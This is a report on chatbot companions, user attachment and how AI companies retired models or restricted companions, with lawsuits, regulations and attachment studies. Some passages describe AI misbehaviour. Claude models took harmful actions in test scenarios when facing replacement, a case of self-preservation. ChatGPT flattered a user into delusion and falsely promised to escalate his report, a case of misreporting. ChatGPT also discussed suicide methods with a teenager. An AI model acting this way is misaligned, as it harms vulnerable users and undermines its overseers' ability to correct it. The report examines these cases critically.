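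OpenAI moved faster on a version for teenagers, which it launched on 18 August 2026. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, reports that this version must not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. He considers this proof that OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer for adults and chooses not to. OpenAI says it should treat adults like adults, and many #Keep4o protesters would have hated such a rule. But the teenage version shows that OpenAI can restrict a chatbot's claims to have feelings.

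By then the company also faced a growing number of lawsuits. In March 2026 at least eight were over users' deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who killed himself in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. OpenAI listed these cases among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. The lawsuits may have made OpenAI keener to retire GPT-4o, but it did not mention them when it announced the retirement.

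Florida sued OpenAI in June. The attorneys general of eight more states filed their own suits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also argue that the company used flattery and imitated human emotion to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent. Four people who say ChatGPT harmed them sued in San Francisco the same day. Their lawyers expect these cases to join about a dozen earlier ones, many of which California's courts are handling together.

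These are allegations, and courts may disagree about them. The states cite whistleblowers and other insiders as evidence that OpenAI should have known about the dangers. Altman's statement that the company had been tracking user attachment for about a year could support that argument, and Turley's surprise at how strongly people felt about a single model would be a limited defence.

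## What Character.AI, Anthropic and the Chinese government changed

A family sued Character.AI over a death before any family sued OpenAI over one. Character.AI runs an app where people talk to artificial characters, many designed by other users. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with them. Six days later Anthropic published commitments on how it would retire its old Claude models. In April 2026 the Chinese government issued rules against making people emotionally dependent on AI. None of the three gave surprise at users' attachment as a reason, so their decisions help show whether a developer has to be surprised before it changes course.

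### Character.AI's teenage users

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021, according to The American Bazaar. De Freitas is not the Julian De Freitas who studied Replika. Shazeer said on a podcast in 2023 that the technology would be very helpful to lonely or depressed people. The company's marketing promised "AI that feels alive", according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The company therefore had good reason to expect that lonely users would grow attached to its chatbots, though Shazeer evidently expected the chatbots to do them good.

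Many people learned of the harm through the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after forming sexual relationships with chatbots on the app. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that his family filed a wrongful death lawsuit in October 2024. The same day, the company introduced changes meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations. More families sued over the following year.

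The 2025 restriction went much further. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, the company would limit them to two hours of chat a day, and lower the limit as the date approached. They could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. To identify under-18s, the company combined its own model with tools from outside firms such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, said in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* that fewer than 10% of about 20 million monthly users identified themselves as minors. That could mean nearly two million teenagers, not counting any who had lied about their age.

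The company said in a statement that the ban was right "given the questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should use the technology. In an interview with Mashable, which CCStartup reposted, Anand denied that he was responding to specific safety concerns. He cited how little was known about the long-term effects on teenagers, and OpenAI's acknowledgement, after a teenage user's suicide, that long conversations can become unpredictable.

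His denial is hard to accept in full. Character.AI had made its first changes on the day the Setzer family sued, and Neowin lists feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents as a reason for the new ones. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) describes growing pressure from lawmakers and "a raft of lawsuits". A company being sued also has a legal reason not to call its product unsafe. Anand may have meant only that no single new finding had prompted the ban. The lawsuits had drawn attention to the deaths, which had brought in the lawmakers, so it is not very meaningful to single out one of them as the cause.

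Character.AI expected teenagers to be upset. Anand said no backlash would change the decision, and a spokesperson said the company had consulted online safety experts and given users lists of other teen forums and mental health resources. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, still thought the ban might lead some children to harm themselves, and asked the state to issue a public warning. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* describes a boy who became despondent when his mother took away his phone to punish him. After he died, she interpreted his despondency as a mix of withdrawal and grief.

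Poonsiriwong and colleagues considered the ban much needed, but they report that several users called it "absolute hell". Character.AI phased it in through four weeks of shrinking time limits, which was gentler than Replika's overnight change. Child safety advocates praised the company, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about its plans for checking ages. Luka's age checks in Italy had been easy to get round.

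California had passed its own law on companion chatbots, SB 243, earlier that October. From January 2026, operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. The law does not ban minors from using companions, so Character.AI went further than California required. The law also has no rules about how a company should withdraw a companion, although Poonsiriwong and colleagues expect regulation to make such withdrawals more common.

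### Anthropic's promises to retired models and their users

Anthropic faced a different problem. Its only loss from letting adults talk to an old Claude model is the cost of running it. It says it has to retire some models because that cost rises roughly in proportion to the number it keeps available.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for at least as long as the company exists. This covers every model it has released publicly and any that it uses significantly in-house from then on. Anthropic also promised to interview each model it retires about the model's development and use, record any preferences about future models, and store the answers with a report. It did not promise to act on those preferences.

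The company gave four reasons for wanting to soften the effects of retirement:

- In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.
- Some users find a particular model "especially useful or compelling", even when newer ones are more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from old models.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic called the most speculative reason.

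Users' attachment is therefore only part of one reason, and Anthropic described it mildly. Neither promise does much for attached users, who cannot talk to stored weights. One smaller measure, a trial version of a support page, was for users. Anthropic published it after trying out its interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers included a request for more guidance for people who had come to value a model facing retirement. Anthropic credits those answers for the page, though users had been complaining about retirements for months.

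Anthropic also promises developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. The dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* show that since November 2025 it has given them almost exactly that, and less than it gave earlier in 2025:

| Model | Notice given | Retirement date | Days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (two versions) | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 76 |
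| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 19 December 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |

Two months' notice is still much longer than the fifteen days OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users in 2026, but it is meant for software developers, who need the time to test a replacement.

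Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, and Anthropic treated it as an exception. In February 2026, seven weeks after retiring it, the company announced that all paying users could keep talking to it and that developers could apply for access. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the model was interesting to study and "beloved by many users", including some of its own staff. Unlike Altman with GPT-4o, some of the people deciding about Opus 3 probably shared users' fondness for the model, which may have influenced their decision.

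Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter. In its retirement interview, the model had expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users, so Anthropic suggested a blog and agreed to post weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays but do not edit them. In its headline, The Decoder complained that Anthropic can't stop humanising its models. The complaint has some merit, because publishing a retired model's reflections invites readers to think of it as a person. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether models have moral status and that acting on their preferences is worthwhile when doing so takes few resources.

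Anthropic did not promise other models the same treatment. Some users who feared that it would withdraw Claude Sonnet 4.5 said they relied on the model emotionally and compared its removal to a personal loss, according to IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition*. One petition, *Consider giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 Legacy Status*, asked Anthropic not to retire the model before 29 September 2026, to give 60 days' warning, and to keep it permanently, for a fee if necessary. Anthropic's schedule met the first two requests but not the third.

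Surprise seems to have played little part in these changes. After the funeral for Claude 3 and the protest over GPT-4o, Anthropic could learn from OpenAI's mistake without repeating it. But no public record shows how much the GPT-4o protest influenced Anthropic's commitments, and three of the company's four reasons for them would have applied without the protest.

#### The case against retiring models at all

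In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the commitments for going further than anything he had seen from other AI companies, but wanted Anthropic to find practical ways to keep old models available. Anima Labs, a small research group, objects to retiring models at all. In *On Deprecations* (2025), its founders, Tessera and Janus, dispute Anthropic's argument about cost. They say computing costs rise and fall with demand, so an old model that few people use needs little capacity. Amazon already hosts Claude models separately and could run old ones for customers who pay in advance. They add that when Anthropic retired one version of Sonnet 3.5, it was still more popular than many newer models on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to models.

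These are reasonable points, but neither side has published the figures needed to settle the question. Tessera and Janus acknowledge that maintaining the software costs money, and this cost grows with every model a company keeps. The popularity of one retired model shows that Anthropic gave up some revenue, but the company may have earned at least as much by running a newer model on the same hardware.

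Tessera and Janus's reply to the promise to keep models' weights bears more directly on attachment. Keeping the weights makes it possible to run a model again, but meanwhile its users' conversations stop, their communities break up, and they move to other tools. The company may also never bring the model back. Tessera and Janus count this mainly as a loss to the model, a view that depends on disputed ideas about what a model is. The argument applies at least as well to users, as the delay in restoring Replika's old version suggests.

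On 20 November 2026, Starlight (2026) renewed the criticism on behalf of Anima Labs in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay that the lab's founders had not reviewed. Starlight argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired, so retiring them is disrespectful and could damage the alignment of later models. Newer models show much less aversion in Anima Labs' data, but Starlight suspects that this is also a bad sign, because those models may have adapted psychologically to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic.

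That suspicion makes the argument difficult to test. If a model's aversion to retirement and its lack of aversion both count against retiring it, no answer from the model could count in favour. A model's statements about its feelings also depend heavily on its training and on how people ask, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own interviews. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the essay.

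### China's rules on emotional dependence

The Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and four other government departments issued interim measures on human-like AI services in April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July. The central rule, in translation, is that a provider must not "excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction" and so damage their real relationships. The measures also forbid providers to offer minors virtual relatives, partners or other intimate relationships. Both rules appear in *My AI Lover Disappeared This Summer* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet Lengshan Record, which interviewed more than ten users.

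Unlike the Italian order against Replika, the Chinese measures addressed users' attachment to chatbots and applied to adults too. The regulators clearly expected people to become dependent on chatbots, so they did not need a developer to be surprised before acting.

On the day the measures took effect, two of China's largest technology companies removed the companions users had made in their general-purpose chatbots. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that Alibaba shut down Qwen's companion feature immediately. ByteDance gave Doubao users until 15 October to move their characters to Maoxiang, another of its apps, before deleting them permanently.

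The rule does not clearly require platforms to remove custom characters. It forbids companies to induce dependence, which is narrower than forbidding adults to have companions, and ByteDance evidently thought companions could continue on Maoxiang. The platforms had not publicly explained their decision by mid-August, but the likely reason is the difficulty of checking what users had made. Doubao had more than 8 million custom characters and 26 million monthly users in May 2024, and by June 2026 it had 382 million monthly users. The platforms could not easily tell which characters were virtual spouses or which users were children. Removing the whole feature was much easier than inspecting every character, and it was a small part of a general assistant's business.

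Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate from Kunming, had talked to a character based on the video game *Genshin Impact* for two years, sometimes for more than five hours a day. She credited him with pulling her out of self-doubt. She told Sixth Tone that she understood the business and regulatory reasons but felt that the company had disregarded users' emotional investment.

Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, usually told her AI companion when she finished work, often close to one in the morning. On the last evening, he said he wanted her beef stew, and she typed that he should wait for her to come home. She then got an error message saying that the platform had deleted him. Another woman, Zhan Wei, discovered that her companion was gone three days after the deletion, when she tried to talk to him about a death in the family.

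The companies had about three months to prepare, but one student first saw a notice on 3 July, twelve days before the removal. The official ways to save a companion were limited to taking screenshots or selecting messages by hand to import into the other app. The student could not transfer any messages because someone else had created the character she talked to, so she lost 673 days of conversation. Doubao and Maoxiang do not share servers, which made users doubt that a character would survive the move. Three days before the removal, Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, released a free tool for exporting conversations, and dozens of people wrote to say they had revived their companions with it.

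Others fought the companies. Consumer complaint sites received nearly a thousand complaints, some users sued, and many left bad reviews for the apps meant to replace what they had lost. One young man ordered 500 grams of fresh cow dung for delivery to a platform founder's address. Protesters commonly said they had no emotional dependence on their companions and were defending their "digital intellectual property". This was partly a tactic to win wider support, and several users had met with contempt when they told people about their companions. Because users have a reason to hide their attachment, regulators will learn less about it from such complaints.

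The regulators had reason to worry. A user surnamed Chen built a Doubao character from recordings of her former boyfriend's voice and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She told Sixth Tone it was an addiction that made her cling to the past. But she did not stop after the shutdown. She moved her data to Maoxiang, joined a group campaigning for users' rights, and paid for another character based on him elsewhere.

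Journalists look for users who are grieving, so a few interviews cannot show whether the measures helped or harmed more people. They do show that expecting users to become attached is different from planning for what happens when they lose what they are attached to. A rule that stopped companies from creating new dependent users would have done much less harm than one that led them to cut off existing ones with twelve days' notice.

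### Designing an ending

Poonsiriwong and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab studied such losses to design better endings. On 7 January 2026 they collected posts from five Reddit forums about chatbots and AI relationships, keeping 307,717 after removing deleted and empty ones. Two researchers read 500 at random and judged that 50 were about the end or disruption of a relationship with a companion. The team then used GPT-5 mini to search the full collection for such posts, and it flagged 86,551, most of them from the Character.AI forum.

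That total is probably much too high. In the sample of 500, the software flagged 68 posts, and the researchers disagreed with it about 27 of them. If one post in ten was relevant across the whole collection, as in the sample, the true total would be nearer 31,000. The main findings do not depend on this total, because they come from about 800 posts that the researchers analysed by hand.

Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company's software. Those who blamed the company for a change tended to believe that the real companion was still there but trapped, so they kept trying to rescue it. One described repeatedly feeding old conversations into new systems, knowing it would fail, as a "cyclical sequence of pain". Users who thought the companion itself had changed were more likely to look back on the relationship and accept that it was over. Those who had chosen to leave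 seemed to recover best, even when leaving hurt. This may be partly because people who delete a companion are often ready to do without it.

The researchers recommend that apps make endings explicit and let users choose them, and that apps give people room to mourn while also directing them towards the rest of their lives. They also recommend that apps treat roleplay as practice for dealing with people and encourage human relationships over continued use. Their sample designs show the companion as a cloud, which people don't expect to last. When a user has managed something difficult, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests that it may be time to finish, then lists what the user has learned.

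In one design, the companion proposes the ending. This could easily feel like rejection, as Luka's scripted refusals did. The project did not test the designs, so nobody knows whether users would experience the cloud's farewell as a graduation or as being left.

The advice to make endings final also seems to conflict with the experiment by Julian De Freitas and his colleagues, in which people expected to mourn less if they could return to the old version of a companion. The two findings can both be right if being able to return helps people but only vaguely hoping to return harms them. If so, Anthropic's continued access to Opus 3 is better for users than its promise to store the weights of its other models, and Doubao's transfer to an app that might not reproduce the same character is close to the worst arrangement.

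Companies also have little commercial reason to build companions that encourage people to leave. Chen knew that her Doubao character had kept her from getting over her former boyfriend. She still said she would "be very willing to pay" if the company brought the feature back.

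## Can developers foresee these reactions before release?

Luka, Microsoft and OpenAI all had some evidence of how users might react before those reactions surprised them. The evidence was often scattered or vague, and many developers argue that they can get better evidence only by releasing a product.

### The case for learning by release

OpenAI has argued for years that it has to learn from real use. In April 2023 it wrote that even extensive research and testing could not show it every way people would use or abuse its technology. Kevin Scott similarly said that nobody could have discovered Bing's behaviour in a laboratory. OpenAI has also argued that iterative deployment gives society time to adjust to each new system.

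The launch of ChatGPT is the best evidence for this view. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and a million people signed up within five days. Outside developers had been using closely related models through the API for months without much public excitement. ChatGPT added more training for conversation, a simple chat window and free access. John Schulman, who helped build ChatGPT, later told MIT Technology Review that he had expected it to gain a following but not to become so popular with the general public.

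Better testing of the model probably would not have predicted ChatGPT's popularity, because the model was not the main change. A trial could have shown that people liked the chat window, but ChatGPT also spread because users showed it to each other, which is difficult to reproduce with a few hundred testers.

ChatGPT's launch is weaker evidence about whether developers can foresee attachment. OpenAI misjudged how many people would use ChatGPT in 2022, but its staff's debate over Replika two years earlier had already shown that some users might become attached to a chatbot.

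### Who bears the cost

When a company learns from a product's release, the public bears the risk of harm. The people who are harmed gain little from what the company learns, which mostly helps those who use the next version.

OpenAI's researchers follow stricter rules when they run a formal experiment. An ethics board approved OpenAI and MIT's month-long trial of ChatGPT's emotional effects before it began, and participants gave informed consent. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that users should know about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and choose to take part. OpenAI released the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering without an ethics board's approval or users' informed consent. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it did not design the update as an experiment, and that most people would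 click through a consent form without reading it.

A company can't learn from harm to its users if it doesn't notice the harm. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged a man named Allan Brooks to believe that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked to report it, ChatGPT falsely replied that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, later analysed more than a million words of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in these conversations.

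OpenAI has people who read disturbing conversations, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed long conversations among the places where the company's safeguards needed strengthening, two and a half years after Microsoft had learned much the same about Bing.

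Better monitoring would answer part of this objection, but it would not justify using a launch to discover something a company could have learned more easily beforehand. The strength of OpenAI's argument therefore depends on how much companies can learn about user reactions before launch.

### "This is our last day together"

OpenAI's testers gave it a hint of these reactions about a year before it removed GPT-4o. In 2024 the company was preparing an advanced voice mode, which let people talk with GPT-4o in a lifelike voice. The *GPT-4o System Card* describes a phase of red teaming in which 65 people tested near-final versions of the model. They used the voice mode in the iPhone app to approximate a customer's experience.

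Quartz reported that OpenAI had noticed some people forming what looked like connections with the model during early red teaming and internal tests. One told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote that such cases appeared benign but needed further investigation.

The remark is interesting because the speaker was reacting to an ending, as GPT-4o's users were in August 2025. It may have been a joke, and even a sincere goodbye after a short test is far from grief. Observations like this can show that a reaction exists, but not how common it will be or how long it will last. Managers can also easily set such observations aside, as OpenAI did with the vibe check in April 2025.

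OpenAI also linked the risk to GPT-4o's voice, warning that a "human-like, high-fidelity voice" might lead people to trust the model too much. Yet many of the people who later mourned GPT-4o wrote about its style and personality, which were also present in text.

### The OpenAI–MIT study

Phang and the other OpenAI researchers expected real-time speech to encourage more emotional use than typing. To test this and related ideas, they studied ordinary ChatGPT users and ran the month-long trial with the MIT Media Lab. They published the results in spring 2025.

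For the study of ordinary users, the researchers wrote 25 questions for a language model to answer about a conversation. These included whether ChatGPT had used a pet name such as "honey" and whether the user was lonely or seeking support. The software checked for broad themes first and moved to more detailed questions only if it found one. It ran about 36 million of these checks on more than 3 million conversations, and no researcher read the text.

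Emotional conversations were concentrated among a few people. The researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode. Most rarely or never triggered a typical check for emotional content. The top tenth triggered the checks regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations. Most users' behaviour changed little during the study, though small groups became noticeably more or less emotional.

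In November 2024 the researchers also surveyed 4,076 users of the voice mode, 1,743 of them heavy users and the other 2,333 chosen at random. Only a minority of each group considered ChatGPT a friend.

#### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, and 981 finished. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions: text, a professional voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person one of three tasks: discussing a daily personal topic, such as a treasured memory; discussing a daily practical topic, such as how to save money; or discussing anything they liked. This produced nine groups of about 109 people each.

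Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, describe the four outcomes they measured with questionnaires:

- **Loneliness**, from 1 to 4.
- **Socialising with other people**, from 0 to 5.
- **Emotional dependence on the chatbot**, from 1 to 5, which included distress at being separated from it.
- **Problematic use**, meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

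#### What it found

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. The researchers had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. Average emotional dependence was low, at 1.45 out of 5 after the first week.

The results for voice did not support the fear that a human-like voice would make people more dependent. Among people who spent the same time with ChatGPT, both voices were associated with less loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use than text. The differences were small. For emotional dependence, the researchers estimated the difference from text at 0.07 for the professional voice and 0.11 for the engaging one.

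In everyday use, by contrast, voice conversations triggered most of the emotional checks three to ten times as often as text conversations did. When the researchers assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations were more emotional. Both results could hold if people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. A developer who looked only at everyday use could easily have mistaken a difference between users for an effect of voice.

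Longer daily use was associated with worse results on all four measures. The advantages of voice also faded among heavier users. Heavy users of the professional voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text. The most common condition among the top tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic, so an appealing voice may still affect results by encouraging people to talk for longer.

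This does not prove that heavy use caused the harm. The researchers assigned people a voice and a task, but participants decided how long to talk, and those who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT more. Socialising less could have led someone to use ChatGPT more, and that use could still have harmed them.

Among heavy users, those given practical topics became more emotionally dependent than those who could talk about anything, so anyone who looks for dependence only in intimate conversations could miss some of it. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions rather than comfort, but they had not tested this.

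The study could have helped OpenAI foresee user reactions, since it showed that looking only at averages misses a small group of heavy users who need separate attention. It showed less about how strong attachment can become. The heaviest user in the trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, while Li, the postgraduate from Kunming, sometimes spent more than five hours a day with her companion. The researchers thought the trial's 28 days might be too short to detect meaningful changes.

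### How many people a test needs

Rare reactions are easy to miss in a small test. For example, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened attachment. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI gave the same percentage for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people were in more than one group.

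Suppose OpenAI picks 1,000 users at random for a test. Each has a 99.85% chance of not being in the attached group, so the chance that the test includes no attached user is:

0.9985^1,000 ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

For a 95% chance of including at least one, the test needs enough people, *n*, to bring the chance of including none down to 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9985) ≈ 1,996, or about 2,000 people.

Even then, OpenAI would expect to find only three attached users, far too few to tell whether a new version makes attachment more common. Suppose an update doubled the share from 0.15% to 0.30%. By the standard formula, an A/B test would need about 15,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 0.15% to 0.18%, it would need about 287,000 in each.

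OpenAI has enough users to run such large tests for rare reactions but does not appear to do so. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the company's A/B tests were relatively small, so its measurements of rare, undesired replies had wide error bars.

These calculations also depend on OpenAI being able to recognise attached users. If software detected 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, then among 100,000 people it would correctly flag 135 and wrongly flag about 1,000. Only about 12% of the people flagged would be attached. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges the same difficulty and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

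Experts do not fully agree on what to look for either. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) distinguishes intense, compulsive or exclusive reliance on a chatbot from the harm that may result. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that these bonds can matter to people, but concluded that the studies had not shown true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million is therefore best read as a rough count of people whose messages look worrying.

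### Why a larger test is not enough

A test with a million people can still mislead developers if it measures the wrong thing. Attached users come back every day, so a company that counts return visits will score their attachment as success. A larger test group in April 2025 would only have made OpenAI more confident about releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o.

The short length of trials is a separate problem. The 0.15% comes from people who may have used ChatGPT for months or years, whereas everyone in a trial of a new model has used it for a few days at most. Even a large trial may therefore include almost nobody who is attached to the new model. Some participants may be attached to the old one, but they will show it only if the trial takes that model away and somebody asks how they feel.

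Some reactions appear only when a company removes or changes a product. Until February 2023, Travis Butterworth looked like a satisfied Replika customer. Usage data from GPT-4o's most devoted users would also have looked excellent until 7 August 2025.

### What OpenAI now tests

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. To pass the emotional reliance test, a model must avoid replies that encourage unhealthy dependence. In OpenAI's example, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and ChatGPT replies that it wants to add to the good things people give the user, not replace them.

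OpenAI draws the test conversations from difficult cases that earlier models handled badly. The conversations are usually very long and already contain undesired replies from older models, so the new model has to recover from them. Another model then grades the new model's final reply.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first results. The version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT used in mid-August replied acceptably in 50.7% of these cases, and the version released on 3 October did so in 97.6%. OpenAI tested the August version only after its launch, because the test did not exist before then. The company had therefore replaced GPT-4o with a model that it believed was better on emotional reliance, but that failed about half of the hard cases the company later wrote.

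The improvement in ordinary use was probably real but smaller than on the test. Failures fell by about 95% on the test and, by OpenAI's estimate, about 80% in live conversations. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about emotional reliance found 42% fewer undesired answers, though that figure has a different baseline and is not directly comparable with the other two. Still, a developer that trains a model to avoid a particular failure should expect its own test to show the largest improvement.

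A month later, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which was more conversational. It did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October model, both on the fixed test and in early live measurements, though OpenAI had little confidence in the live result. The slower GPT-5.1 Thinking also did slightly worse on the fixed test but clearly did better in live use. OpenAI released both and said it would investigate.

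#### Conversations with a simulated user

OpenAI has since added tests with simulated users, which it ran before its August 2026 update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that the simulated user responds to what the model writes, so each conversation can develop differently. OpenAI checks every reply and reports what share of them follow its policies. These tests are closer to a long conversation with ChatGPT than a test of a single reply can be.

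The next table compares that card's results with those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published three months later. A score of 1 means every reply was acceptable.

| Model | Emotional reliance, May 2026 card | Emotional reliance, August 2026 card | Self-harm, May 2026 card | Self-harm, August 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.976 | – | 0.842 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.992 | – | 0.976 | – |
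| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.995 | 0.987 | 0.924 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.913 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | 0.989 | – | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.961 | – | 0.901 |

The scores for emotional reliance are high, but they are averages over many messages. A score of 0.961 means that about one reply in 26 breaks OpenAI's policy, so a conversation with 50 replies would contain about two. Ordinary conversations should go much better, because OpenAI chose hard cases for the test.

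The table also shows why reading a trend across system cards is risky. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.924 on self-harm in May and 0.816 in August. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test conversations change, and that it may retest a later version of an older model. It did not consider the drops in emotional reliance scores for GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol statistically significant.

OpenAI's more recent GPT-6 Astra card reports fewer setbacks. According to OpenAI, Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's main tests of difficult conversations, and better in all six categories of tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance.

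In August 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol followed the company's rules on emotional reliance in 92.1% of difficult cases written for under-18s. But when Common Sense Media tested the teenage version of ChatGPT that autumn, it found that the product failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The results don't necessarily contradict each other, because OpenAI tested its models against its own rules while Common Sense Media judged the finished product. For parents, a score above 90% is therefore not proof that the product is safe.

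### Do these tests predict real reactions?

OpenAI's results give some reason for doubt. Simulated conversations and live trials gave conflicting results in August 2026, as they had to a lesser degree for GPT-5.5 Instant in May. The live trials may have missed a rare problem, or the simulation may have been too pessimistic.

Even if the two kinds of test agreed perfectly, developers still could not be sure how users would react, because both kinds examine the model's replies. They can show whether ChatGPT encourages someone to depend on it, but not whether that person becomes dependent. Someone can grow attached to a chatbot that follows every rule, simply because it is patient and always available.

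Academic benchmarks have the same gap. *INTIMA* (2025) uses 368 prompts to test how models respond to people who treat them as companions. The researchers collected 698 posts containing the word "companion" from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and identified 31 kinds of behaviour. Three language models then each wrote four prompts for every kind, and the researchers dropped four. The prompts are therefore based on behaviour people described, but language models wrote them.

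*CompanionBench* (2026) introduces longer, interactive tests in Chinese and English. They are meant to distinguish real support from a show of warmth, because a single score for empathy can reward flattery. Models designed for roleplay ranked near the bottom even though they were the most immersive. The tests may identify better companions, but they do not predict which users will grieve if they lose one, and people might miss a supportive companion more than a bad one.

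Nobody appears to have published evidence that a model's score on either benchmark, or in tests with OpenAI's simulated users, predicts how many people will become attached to the model. Phang and colleagues tested the automated checks in the OpenAI–MIT study more directly, by comparing their results with the survey answers of about 400 heavy users. People who called ChatGPT a friend, or who said that changes to the model distressed them, triggered the checks more often. The checks therefore measure something that users recognise in themselves, but they need real conversations, which a developer has only after release.

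### Asking people what they would miss

That survey also asked about the kind of reaction that later surprised OpenAI. Both heavy users and the random sample appeared sensitive to changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more distress. OpenAI collected these answers about nine months before it removed GPT-4o and published the finding several months before the removal.

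This finding makes it harder to excuse Nick Turley's surprise at how attached people were to one model, though it was not a precise forecast. The survey question was about changes, not the removal of a model, and the respondents had chosen to answer a pop-up on ChatGPT's website. The finding was also just one sentence in a long paper about emotional use. But it gave OpenAI a good reason to ask a more specific question before August 2025.

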